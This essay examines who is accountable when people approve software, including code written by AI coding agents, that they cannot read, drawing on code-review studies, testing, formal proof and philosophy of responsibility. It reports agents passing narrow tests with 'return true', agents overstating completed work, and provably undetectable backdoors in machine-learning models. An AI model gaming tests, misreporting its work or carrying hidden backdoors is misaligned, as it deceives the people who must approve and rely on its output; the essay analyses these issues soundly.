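# Accountability for approving software that the signer cannot read

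## What does a sign-off certify, and when can the signer not read the system?

A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person that lets a product, change or document go forward. Civil engineers seal drawings, drug makers employ experts to certify batches of medicine, and in software a developer or manager approves a change before it is added to the program that customers run. People normally take a sign-off to mean that the signer examined and understood what they approved, but with software this is often wrong. The program may be too long to read, its owner may keep it secret, the signer may lack the training, or the product may contain a neural network, which nobody can read as they would a contract.

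Some people who could read the software have also stopped doing so. On 23 July 2026 Robert C. Martin, author of the programming book *Clean Code*, wrote that his current strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents", because only then could he benefit from their productivity. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, tests and submits software changes with little step-by-step direction. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Martin says he instead surrounds the agents with many constraints, such as unit tests, which try out small pieces of a program; Gherkin tests, which describe the expected behaviour in near-ordinary language; and mutation testing, which plants faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them. He had "very high confidence" in code that met all these constraints. By October, Seemann writes, Martin had "walked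 back on his harness use" (the harness is the apparatus around the agents), which is a smaller change than going back to reading the code.

Someone who works as Martin did in July can inspect two things when approving a release. One is the artifact being approved, which may be source code, a compiled program, a device, or the weights of a trained model. The other is its history, the record of how people or machines specified, made, changed, tested and approved it. Martin did not read the artifact and trusted a history that he had largely designed himself.

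An approval does not show what the signer looked at. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the product documentation of four coding agents with eighteen policy documents in which seven vendors allocate responsibility for the output. It starts with the pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval before it enters the shared code. Its approval shows that someone with the authority to approve it did so, but not what that person understood. The vendors' terms make the user responsible for checking the output, yet the documentation in the study describes no record that the user did so. For example, the terms of Cursor, a widely used coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, while its documentation describes a product that performs the evaluation and stores the result as an approval.

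These findings about published documents are little evidence of what software teams do in practice. Claims that something is missing are also easy to get wrong. Other readers rechecked eight such claims from the study and refuted five. But the observation about understanding doesn't depend on that count, because it follows from what an approval contains.

### Accountability, blame and liability

How much a thin record matters depends on who may later question the signer about it, and what they may ask. This relation is usually called accountability. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complains that in political talk the word has become a dustbin for good intentions, and proposes a narrow definition. An actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum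 is whoever has standing to ask, which for a sign-off might be the signer's manager, a regulator, a professional association or a court. The consequences may be formal, such as fines, disciplinary measures or criminal penalties, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.

Openness alone is therefore not enough for accountability. Martin explained publicly how he worked, but nobody had required him to, and he was not answering to any particular forum. A developer who gives the same explanation to an accident investigator is in a different position.

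This definition requires the actor to explain their conduct. A signer who read the code can describe how they read it, and a signer who relied on tests can explain why they chose those tests and what the tests showed. Reliance here means signing on the basis of other people's or systems' work without repeating it. The definition leaves the forum to judge whether either answer is good enough.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later work that divides the process into similar steps, stresses that accountability takes place after the fact, when a forum has to establish what happened and who caused it. By then the signer may have changed jobs, and the agent's working session may be gone. The forum has to rely on the records that survive, so it is a practical problem that an ordinary approval records so little. The link between accounts and records is old. Bovens traces the word "accountability"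 to bookkeeping, and to William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to provide a count of their possessions.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished. It can exist without moral fault, as when a manufacturer has to pay for a defect that no reasonable inspection would have found. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves praise or blame, which depends on what that person knew, could have known and could control. Philosophers dispute whether anybody deserves blame for some acts of machines. Accountability, liability and moral responsibility can easily occur separately. A manager who approves a release without looking at it, and is lucky enough that nothing goes wrong, has behaved badly but owes nobody compensation and may never have to explain the decision. A careful colleague whose release fails may face a long inquiry and be found blameless. The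 distinction is harder to keep in French, German, Spanish, Japanese and many other languages, which have no exact equivalent of "accountability" as distinct from "responsibility".

Programmers who write about AI tend to treat the three as one, understandably, because an organisation looking for a culprit does the same. In a March 2026 essay, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, Seemann argues that nobody can hold a language model accountable, that its vendor will say it never meant the system to run without human supervision, and that the search for a scapegoat usually ends near the bottom of the organisation. Seemann's example is James Robert Liang, an engineer sentenced to prison for his part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Liang's case did not involve AI. It shows that an individual engineer can go to prison over a company's software, but not how a court would treat someone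 who approved code in good faith without reading it. In the October essay, Seemann imagines a developer blaming the model and a judge replying that the developer signed off on the release. That is a plausible forecast, but it is not yet established law.

### Four reasons why a signer cannot read

For the purposes of a sign-off, a system is unreadable if the signer cannot understand it in the time available. The same program can therefore be readable to one person and unreadable to a colleague. Systems are unreadable for different reasons, which require different remedies.

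The most common reason a signer cannot read a system is its size. Google's agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of code for Zircon, the core of the company's Fuchsia operating system, in Rust, a language built to avoid memory errors. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the rewrites are still going through audits, testing in emulation and review before production use. A competent engineer could follow any line of this code. But even at 2,000 lines a day, a generous rate, reading it all once would take 400 working days, and the code would almost certainly change in that time. The signer could overcome this problem with more time. Hiring more readers would get the code read, but the signer would then be relying on their reports.

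Missing expertise is a separate obstacle. The non-technical manager in Seemann's March essay would understand little more of the program even with all the code on screen and a free month to study it. Seemann suggests that being "non-technical" might be a valid defence for such a manager. Training would remove the obstacle but take years. More often, an organisation will hire an expert to read the code, but the manager who signs still won't understand it and will have to decide how far to trust the expert.

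Commercial secrecy can also stop a signer who has the time and skill to read a system, because the owner withholds the material. Google published a 217-page safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. In the long review *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the independent commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the report's account of the layers of safeguards around the model vague, wanted more detail, and attributed the vagueness to trade secrets. A company deciding whether to build Argon into its own product would lack the same detail. Access would solve this problem completely, and a contract, a confidentiality agreement or a legal power of inspection can provide it. However, the owner or the legislature decides whether to grant access, and the signer cannot make up for its absence by working harder.

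The last cause is the form of the artifact. A neural network's weights are numbers, many billions of them in large models, which an automatic training process adjusts until the model performs well. They contain no written rules that a reader could check. Google has all of Argon's weights, and the specialists and budget to study them, yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model largely through capability tests, outside safety testing and assessments of how it behaves. Researchers can trace some behaviours to structures inside a network, but they are still far from being able to read one. More time, money or access would not make the weights readable with present methods; that would take a scientific advance. A compiled program also looks like a mass of numbers, but it is a milder case because somebody normally holds the source code, and the obstacle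 is then secrecy.

In practice, the causes often occur together. For example, a hospital administrator may have to approve a diagnostic product that contains a trained model. The vendor keeps the code secret, and the administrator could not understand it even if the vendor shared it. A specialist hired to help would find too much code to read in the time available, and the product's central component would be a set of weights that even the vendor's own engineers cannot read. A promise of "full access" may therefore remove one obstacle and leave the others.

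### How often the question comes up

Ten years ago a programmer could regard approving unreadable software as a problem for buyers and managers, because whoever approved a change was usually looking at a manageable amount of a colleague's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding changed at one AI company. Until 2023 people wrote the code. From 2023 to 2025 they used chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into their editors, so a person handled every piece. In 2025 and 2026 agents began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files.

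AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (ixbt.com, 2026), which covers the same safety report, gives AI's share of the production code as above 75%. The share of pull requests that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and the 88% is apparently the remainder. The ixbt.com article also reports that a person checks every change before release.

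So for roughly one change in eight, that check may be the first time a person has dealt with the code since assigning the task. The other seven are less reassuring than they seem, because someone can redirect an agent twice without reading the code it produces.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai, the company's chief executive, has since called the number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches. He prefers other measures. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that in the four weeks after Argon's introduction, engineers submitted 30% more changes,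 which also meant 30% more to approve, and had to reverse a third fewer. This is decent evidence that the code did not get worse over the month, although engineers reverse changes only when they notice faults.

Figures from other companies are less reliable because they come from surveys. In a survey by the code-analysis firm Sonar, which EconoTimes also cites, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. TechRadar's *Nearly all software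 teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* summarises another survey, in which 81% of teams admitted to merging AI-generated code that they did not fully understand. A seller of AI code review sponsored the poll of 377, and a testing company produced the survey with the 81% figure, so both had an interest in alarming answers. Neither result shows how well the same people understood their colleagues' code before they adopted AI tools.

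Behavioural data support this, though they also come from a vendor. LinearB, which measures the productivity of software teams, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. According to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish report on the study, changes made by agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, and large changes made with AI were 2.6 times the size of comparable ones made without it. An agent's change may also lack a clear owner to see it through review and approval. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes the same problem from inside one team, where an enormous pull request showed that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

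### Vouching for the artifact or for its history

A person who approves a software change can certify two different things. The first is that they have examined the program and it does what it should. The second is that they have checked the record of which people and systems made the program, how they made it, and which tests it passed, and are satisfied that this record is true and sufficient.

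Tests can support either statement. A signer who runs a test and studies the result has evidence about the product, while one who sees a record that the test ran and passed has evidence about the process and depends on whoever or whatever made the record. Martin's position in July was between these two, since he had set up the constraints himself but left the agents to satisfy them.

The two statements can also be false under different conditions. The statement about the artifact is false if the program contains a serious fault, however diligently the signer read it. The statement about the history can still be true, because a program can pass every test on the list and go wrong in a way that nobody thought to test. Conversely, a sound program may come with a fabricated record. In an ordinary approval, the signer does not specify which statement they mean, and the difference may emerge only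 when a forum starts asking questions. A signer who vouched for the artifact then has to explain how they missed the fault, while one who vouched for the history has to explain why that record was enough for that program.

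## What can reading, AI review or proof tell the signer?

A signer who vouches for the artifact claims to have examined it, and that claim is limited by what an examination can find. Researchers have been measuring what examinations find since the 1970s, mostly by studying programmers who could read the code.

### What people find when they read code

In 1976 Michael Fagan described a formal inspection, in which a small team prepared separately, met under a trained moderator, recorded each defect and approved nothing until someone had verified the repairs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) relates Fagan's finding that inspections caught most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. But the meetings were slow, and most organisations have since replaced them with a lighter review, in which colleagues look at a change on their own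 screens when they have time and type comments beside the lines. An ordinary approval today is based on this lighter review, if there was any review at all.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what Microsoft's programmers expected of code review with what it produced. The 873 programmers who answered the survey ranked finding defects as the main reason for reviewing. Yet of 570 comments in 200 review discussions, only 78, or 14%, were about defects, and most of those concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five concerned security. Comments about making code tidier or more readable were twice as common as comments about defects. The main obstacle to finding defects seems to have been understanding the code. One tester said that this took up most of the reviewing time, and the programmers rated finding defects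 as the purpose of review that required the deepest understanding of a change. Some reviewers admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in code they did not work on themselves.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), also from Microsoft, reports that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least 50% were about how easy the code would be to maintain. The title overstates this finding. The blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* (Entropic Thoughts) argues that the share of comments about defects is not the share of defects that reviewers catch. If each review drew four comments on average, 15% would still mean six comments about defects for every ten reviews. To know what the reviewers missed, somebody would have to count the defects in the code before review, and neither Microsoft study reports such a count.

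Czerwonka and colleagues offer more useful evidence on who should review code and how much they should review at a time. Programmers found 33% of the comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the third time the reviewer reviewed it. The share of useful comments also fell as changes grew, noticeably once a change touched 20 or more files. Someone who approves a very large change in unfamiliar code is therefore reviewing it under poor conditions, and the LinearB figures on the size of AI-assisted changes suggest that this is becoming more common.

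Whether poor reading leads to worse software is harder to establish. Farrag and Saber regard a study by McIntosh and colleagues as the closest measurement. It found that in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, components had more defects after release when reviewers had participated little in reviewing their changes, including when they approved changes without discussion. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) repeated the analysis on the original data and on data from Chrome, and found that the apparent influence of review was unstable and depended heavily on which variables the model included. Earlier defects, module size and authorship were most strongly related to later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had a history of many defects, and those files went on to have more. On this interpretation, a silent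 approval is a warning sign, but more discussion would not necessarily have prevented the defect.

Reviewers often approve changes without commenting. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) found that 64.7% of pull requests from five large projects went through review without a comment. (LGTM stands for "looks good to me", the usual phrase for approving a change.) When they inspected reviews by hand, superficial ones were 3.5 times as common among those without comments. However, developers did not reopen the associated issues significantly more often. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have found nothing to comment on or may have barely looked, and the signer cannot tell which from the approval alone.

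Their result about late changes is more relevant to a sign-off. Pull requests without comments tended to contain more commits (saved changes to the code) made after the reviewer had approved. The signer has then approved code that did not exist when they signed, so even a careful reading could not have covered it.

### Reading code that an AI wrote

Programmers report that they are stricter with code from an AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human and AI pull requests. About 65% said they began with less trust in the AI's work, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving it. While doubts remained, 43.9% would block approval of an AI change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. For AI changes, respondents also relied less on test coverage, and 55.2% said that reasoning through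 the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human changes.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision to the code. The experiment varied between participants how complex the code was, whether the revision was labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and whether it was correct. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect and did not change the effect of complexity.

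The experiment is compatible with the survey. A label on one short revision gives a reviewer much less to react to than a whole pull request from an agent, which may also make the reviewer wonder who will maintain the code. In the survey, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause over an AI change, twice the share for human changes. Labels may also matter in some settings even though the experiment found no supported effect. Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller laboratory studies that did find some effect. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the source. In the other, 28 participants checked AI code more thoroughly, and in some respects repaired it better, if they knew where it came from. But the experiment, with 385 people, is by far the largest of the three. It does not support labelling AI code as a way to make reviewers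 careful, and simpler changes look more promising.

Records from working projects add to the doubt about human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion article on what appears to be the same survey, summarises several studies of such records. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. The extra rounds could mean closer reading, but some may be further instructions to the agent, since Duma and colleagues found that the people involved were often steering it rather than independently examining its code. They also found that many AI pull requests received no review at all and that automated agents did much of the reviewing of the rest. People's comments still often concern matters other than correctness. Haider and Zimmermann sorted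 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests and found frequent remarks on documentation, style and restructuring, as well as testing and security.

### Faults that reading cannot reach

All this concerns readers who get tired, rush, or lack background. Two results in computer science apply even to a reader who reads every line and misses nothing.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, presented the older of them in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers normally use an existing copy to compile the next one. Thompson described a compiler that someone had altered in two ways. When it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret password. When it compiled the clean source code of the compiler itself, it added both alterations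 to the result. The attacker could then remove every trace from the source code, because each new compiler would inherit the alterations from the old one. A signer could read all the source code of the login program and the compiler and correctly report that both were clean, but the login program running on the machine would still accept the secret password.

David A. Wheeler developed a response, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral thesis. To use it, a checker needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler of different origin.

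1. They compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result will differ from the suspect executable byte for byte, because two compilers translate the same text differently, but it should do the same job.
2. They use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. They compare the output with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source code. If nobody has tampered with anything, the two files are identical.

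If the files match, the executable corresponds to its source code, unless the second compiler contains an attack that fits this case. An attacker would have had to corrupt both, which is far more difficult than corrupting one. The method does require compilers that always produce the same output from the same input, and an innocent detail such as an embedded date can spoil the match. It also leaves the source code itself unexamined. So Wheeler's check rescues the signer's reading from Thompson's attack, but somebody still has to do the reading. (Signed statements about how a program was built, known as build attestations, address the same gap by another route.)

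The difficulty is worse with neural networks, because there is no clean source code to inspect instead. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest company hired to train a model can deliver one that behaves normally in ordinary use, but whose answers the company can change at will by slightly altering the input. One of their theorems shows that if the buyer can only run the model and look at its answers, no efficient procedure (one that finishes in a feasible time as the problem grows) will find an input on which the tampered model differs from the honest one. Another theorem shows that even a buyer who also has the weights and the training data has no efficient way to tell the tampered model from an honest one.

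Both theorems assume that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are too hard for any feasible computer to solve, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The theorem about full access also covers only particular kinds of simple network and training method, not the large models in commercial use. The paper is only about deliberate sabotage, so it gives no reason to think that accidental flaws are as hard to find. Still, a company that buys a model from a stranger can't count on an expert with full access to rule out tampering. For that assurance, it has to learn who trained the model and how.

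### Can another model do the reading?

People read slowly and dislike large changes. An AI reviewer can go through fifty files without a break, so it is an obvious substitute, and many teams already use one. Farrag and Saber found that Cursor's documentation describes automatic approval for changes below a risk level that a person sets once in advance. That person therefore approves a class of changes before any of them exist.

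How much an AI reviewer catches depends on the model and the kind of fault. Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that people reviewing with AI assistance report more low-severity problems but no additional serious ones. Models have improved quickly, so this finding may not hold for newer ones. A signer needs a way to judge the reviewer in use now, and a tempting option is to check whether a second model gives the same verdict.

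Agreement can be nearly worthless. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with numbers. Two graders judge 100 pieces of work. Both pass 85 of them, both fail 5, and they split on the remaining 10, five each way. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds impressive. But each grader passes 90% of everything, and two graders who handed out passes at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the work. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

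κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time without catching a single fault, and kappa is then undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

Graders who make the same mistakes also agree more than chance predicts, so a high kappa would not show that their judgments are correct. Suppose that each of two AI reviewers misses 10% of faulty changes. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the second misses six in ten of the faults that the first missed, both will miss 6%. If they miss exactly the same faults, both will miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds cost without catching any more faults. Each reviewer's own miss rate is 10% in all three cases, so testing the reviewers separately cannot show which case applies.

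Two AI reviewers will probably miss some of the same errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Two AI reviewers may come from the same company, share most of their training data, and read the same misleading description of the change. If a copy of the same model wrote the code, it may have misread the requirement too. For example, if a shop promises refunds within 30 days and the agent counts only working days, a reviewer that interprets the promise the same way will find the code correct.

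The remedy is to test the reviewers together on changes with known defects. In another of Jarmak's examples, 1,000 changes contain 950 routine ones, 30 borderline ones and 20 with defects. A representative sample of 100 would include only two defective changes, and missing one of them would move the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The tester therefore has to collect many more defective changes than a representative sample would contain, for example 40 of each type, and then reweight the results to match real conditions.

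Testing an AI reviewer requires deciding which changes are faulty, and that decision is easily handed to a model too. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 patches, including some that look right but are wrong, and disclosed in detail who had done what. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic and drafted the paper. For one research question, it also drafted the reference behaviours, classified the reviews together with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and settled disagreements between the two. No person checked those classifications. The three authors did check the patch labels, 30 each, and the first author ruled on each proposed change to a label. They also reviewed the analysis and the text and "take full responsibility" for the content, so they too signed off on a model's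 work. Their disclosure at least lets readers see which results people checked and which rest on a model's judgment of models in its own family.

### Tests, and agents that aim at them

Running a program provides evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the code. This evidence is better than an agent's own report that the work is done. Jarmak records 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work on every attempt, but an outside check accepted only 44% of it.

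Tests become less reliable when the agent can see them. StrongDM, a company that makes software for controlling access to computer systems, had a team whose rules forbade people to write or review the code. Its agents found that they could pass some narrowly written tests with the instruction "return true". For example, a function that should check whether a user may open a file would then approve everyone, and it would pass if the tests tried only permitted users. The agents need not have intended to deceive anyone, because the team had asked for code that passed the tests and this was the shortest code that did.

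StrongDM responded with "scenarios", which describe a user's whole task. It keeps them outside the code, where the agents cannot read them. The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers hold back part of their data so that a model cannot memorise the answers. Because a scenario may have several acceptable outcomes, the team also stopped using simple pass-or-fail results. Instead, a model evaluates many runs and estimates what fraction would satisfy the user.

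Hiding the tests deals with "return true", but it becomes less effective with use. Each time the team tells an agent that a scenario failed and asks for a repair, it reveals something about that scenario, and after enough rounds the tests are no longer really hidden. The team would need to keep writing new ones or reserve some for the final decision. The judge is also a model, so it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Hidden tests, like visible ones, also cover only situations that somebody thought of.

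Mutation testing, which Robert Martin included among his constraints, addresses the same weakness by planting faults in the code and checking whether the tests catch them. A suite that "return true" would pass should miss many of these faults. A signer who sees that the tests caught nearly all of them has some evidence that the tests are demanding, but still doesn't know whether they check for the right things. Regulators of nuclear and aviation software have had to decide how much a long run of tests without failure can establish, which is a statistical question.

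### Proof and the specification

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, not just the cases that a test tries. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code always meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, checks each step. The signer reads the specification instead of the code. The proof can be enormous and unpleasant to read, but this matters little because the checker will reject it if a step is wrong.

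Suppose that a hospital uses a function that takes a list of patients and returns them in order of urgency. Let *y* be the list it returns, and *u* the urgency score of a patient. The specification might consist of one requirement:

for any two positions *i* < *j* in the list, *u*(*y*ᵢ) ≥ *u*(*y*ⱼ)

If the only requirement for a function that sorts a hospital's patients is that nobody is placed behind a less urgent patient, an agent could satisfy it with a function that always returns an empty list, since an empty list contains no two patients in the wrong order. The proof would be short and correct, but the hospital would lose track of every patient. The specification must also require that each patient appears in the output exactly as often as in the input, which rules out that function. With a proof of both requirements, the signer doesn't need to know how the function sorts, whether it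 takes five lines of code or five hundred.

The specification is still incomplete. Neither requirement determines who comes first when two patients have the same score, even if one has waited six hours longer. The proof would still hold if the function always put the newcomer first in a tie, or if it took an hour to run. A careful nurse would probably notice the first omission at once, and a programmer the second. The proof checker can't detect either, because it only compares the code with the specification.

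With a proof, the signer may therefore have much less to read, but must read it very well. The signer also depends on the proof's assumptions and on the checker, which its designers try to keep small enough for experts to examine. If the proof is about source code, a compiler still has to translate that code, so Thompson's argument applies again.

Mathematicians recently had to decide whether to accept a proof on these terms. The theorem that classifies the finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, that human readers had missed in the published arguments.

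A mathematician can rely on the new version without reading what the agents wrote. They need to check only that the final statement is the classification theorem, that the definitions it uses are the usual ones, and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. This still takes an expert, since a subtly wrong definition would do the same damage as the hospital's missing requirement, but one person can finish it.

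Software teams seldom start with an agreed specification. Group theorists had agreed on what the theorem said long before anyone gave it to a machine, but a company that orders a payroll system is usually still working out what it wants when the first version arrives. If the agents write the specification too, a misunderstanding in it can carry over into the code and the proof without causing any contradiction. For the parts of a product that consist of a trained network, often nobody can write a specification at all. Engineers train a network to recognize pedestrians because they have no formula for "this photograph shows a pedestrian". Researchers can prove narrower things about some networks, for example that slightly brightening a given photograph will not change the answer, but that answer may already be wrong.

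## Is it wrong to approve what one does not understand?

Suppose a developer has two hours to approve a 4,000-line change to the program that a pharmacy chain uses to fill prescriptions. A coding agent wrote the change. All the tests pass, so the developer looks through a few files and approves it. But the change removed a warning about two drugs that patients should not take together, which no test covered, and a customer who takes both ends up in hospital. The developer neither wrote the fault nor knew about it, but still seems to have done something wrong.

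Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person for a harm. The control condition requires that the person could have acted differently and so affected the outcome. The knowledge condition, or epistemic condition, requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

The developer controlled the approval, since they could have refused or asked for another day, but they had much less control over what the agent put into the code. The deadline also matters, because control comes in degrees, and refusing might have led to anything from an awkward conversation to losing the job. If the manager would then have asked a more obliging colleague to approve the code, refusing would not have helped the customer.

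The knowledge condition is harder to apply. The developer did not know the warning was gone and could not have read 4,000 lines properly in two hours, but they knew they had not read them. A driver who shuts their eyes for three seconds doesn't know there is a cyclist ahead, but that doesn't excuse them. The developer may therefore fail the knowledge condition for the missing warning and still meet it for approving code unread.

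### The responsibility gap

With some machines, perhaps nobody meets the two conditions. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued for this in roughly five steps.

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do. If it does that, the operator answers for the result, and if it does something else, the manufacturer does. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
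3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules in response to surroundings that its maker never saw. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. Often no human expert can supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has information that the expert lacks, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

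People must then either blame someone unjustly or accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody can justly answer for it. Matthias gives the example of an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since delivery.

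This argument fits the pharmacy's program poorly. Source code stays the same after approval until somebody changes it, and a competent reader could have noticed the missing warning in a few days. Only the part of the fourth step about cost applies. But if supervision was possible and somebody decided that it was too expensive, somebody had control. The argument works better for a neural network that keeps learning after release. A network whose weights no longer change is an intermediate case, since its behaviour is fixed but nobody can predict all of it.

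Matthias considers having a human expert check each of the machine's decisions, but rejects the idea. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If every such machine came with an expert to check it, he argues, nobody would need the machine. Robert Martin gave much the same reason for not reading his agents' code.

Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, which weakens his conclusion considerably. Someone can therefore be responsible for putting an unpredictable machine into use even if nobody is responsible for what it did on a particular occasion. The same applies to someone who signs off on software, because signing off is a decision to put it into use.

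### Many hands and the nearest human

Responsibility can also be hard to assign for software that does not use machine learning. In the essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm caused by computers. She revisited them with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

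One barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands. Several teams write parts of a program, using components from other companies, and the program runs on hardware that may fail. At the pharmacy chain, each person involved can point to someone else whose contribution looks larger: one person described the task to the agent, another chose the tests, a vendor supplied the agent, a manager set the deadline, and the developer approved the change.

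Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard, like bad weather. Machine learning makes this excuse sound more respectable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time. After a wrong diagnosis, its developers can say that it fell within the expected 6%. Cooper and colleagues regard this margin of error as the result of human decisions. Matthias holds that such a percentage does not help assign responsibility, because it does not rule out errors. Cooper and colleagues have the better view, because whoever decided that 6% was acceptable can explain why.

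People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing. The remaining barrier to accountability is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products, while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for damage those products cause. Cooper and colleagues add that companies can also scapegoat users by blaming misuse when the product's instructions were unclear or misleading.

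*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how this happens to people who operate automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish develops the idea from two accidents, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

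Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings and handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, so for a time one pushed while the other pulled. When the angle of the wings was steepest, the computer rejected the reading and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died, four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

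American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but traces part of the problem to how regulators certify an autopilot. They count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, if an accident arises from the handover, only the pilot can have failed. Software approvals can work the same way. If the agent finished its task and the tests ran as designed, the fault must lie with whoever clicked "approve". Farrag and Saber see the pattern Elish describes in the documentation of coding agents.

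Elish writes more about public blame than about law, and does not claim that operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, investigators had already studied the causes for months and found the manufacturer at fault.

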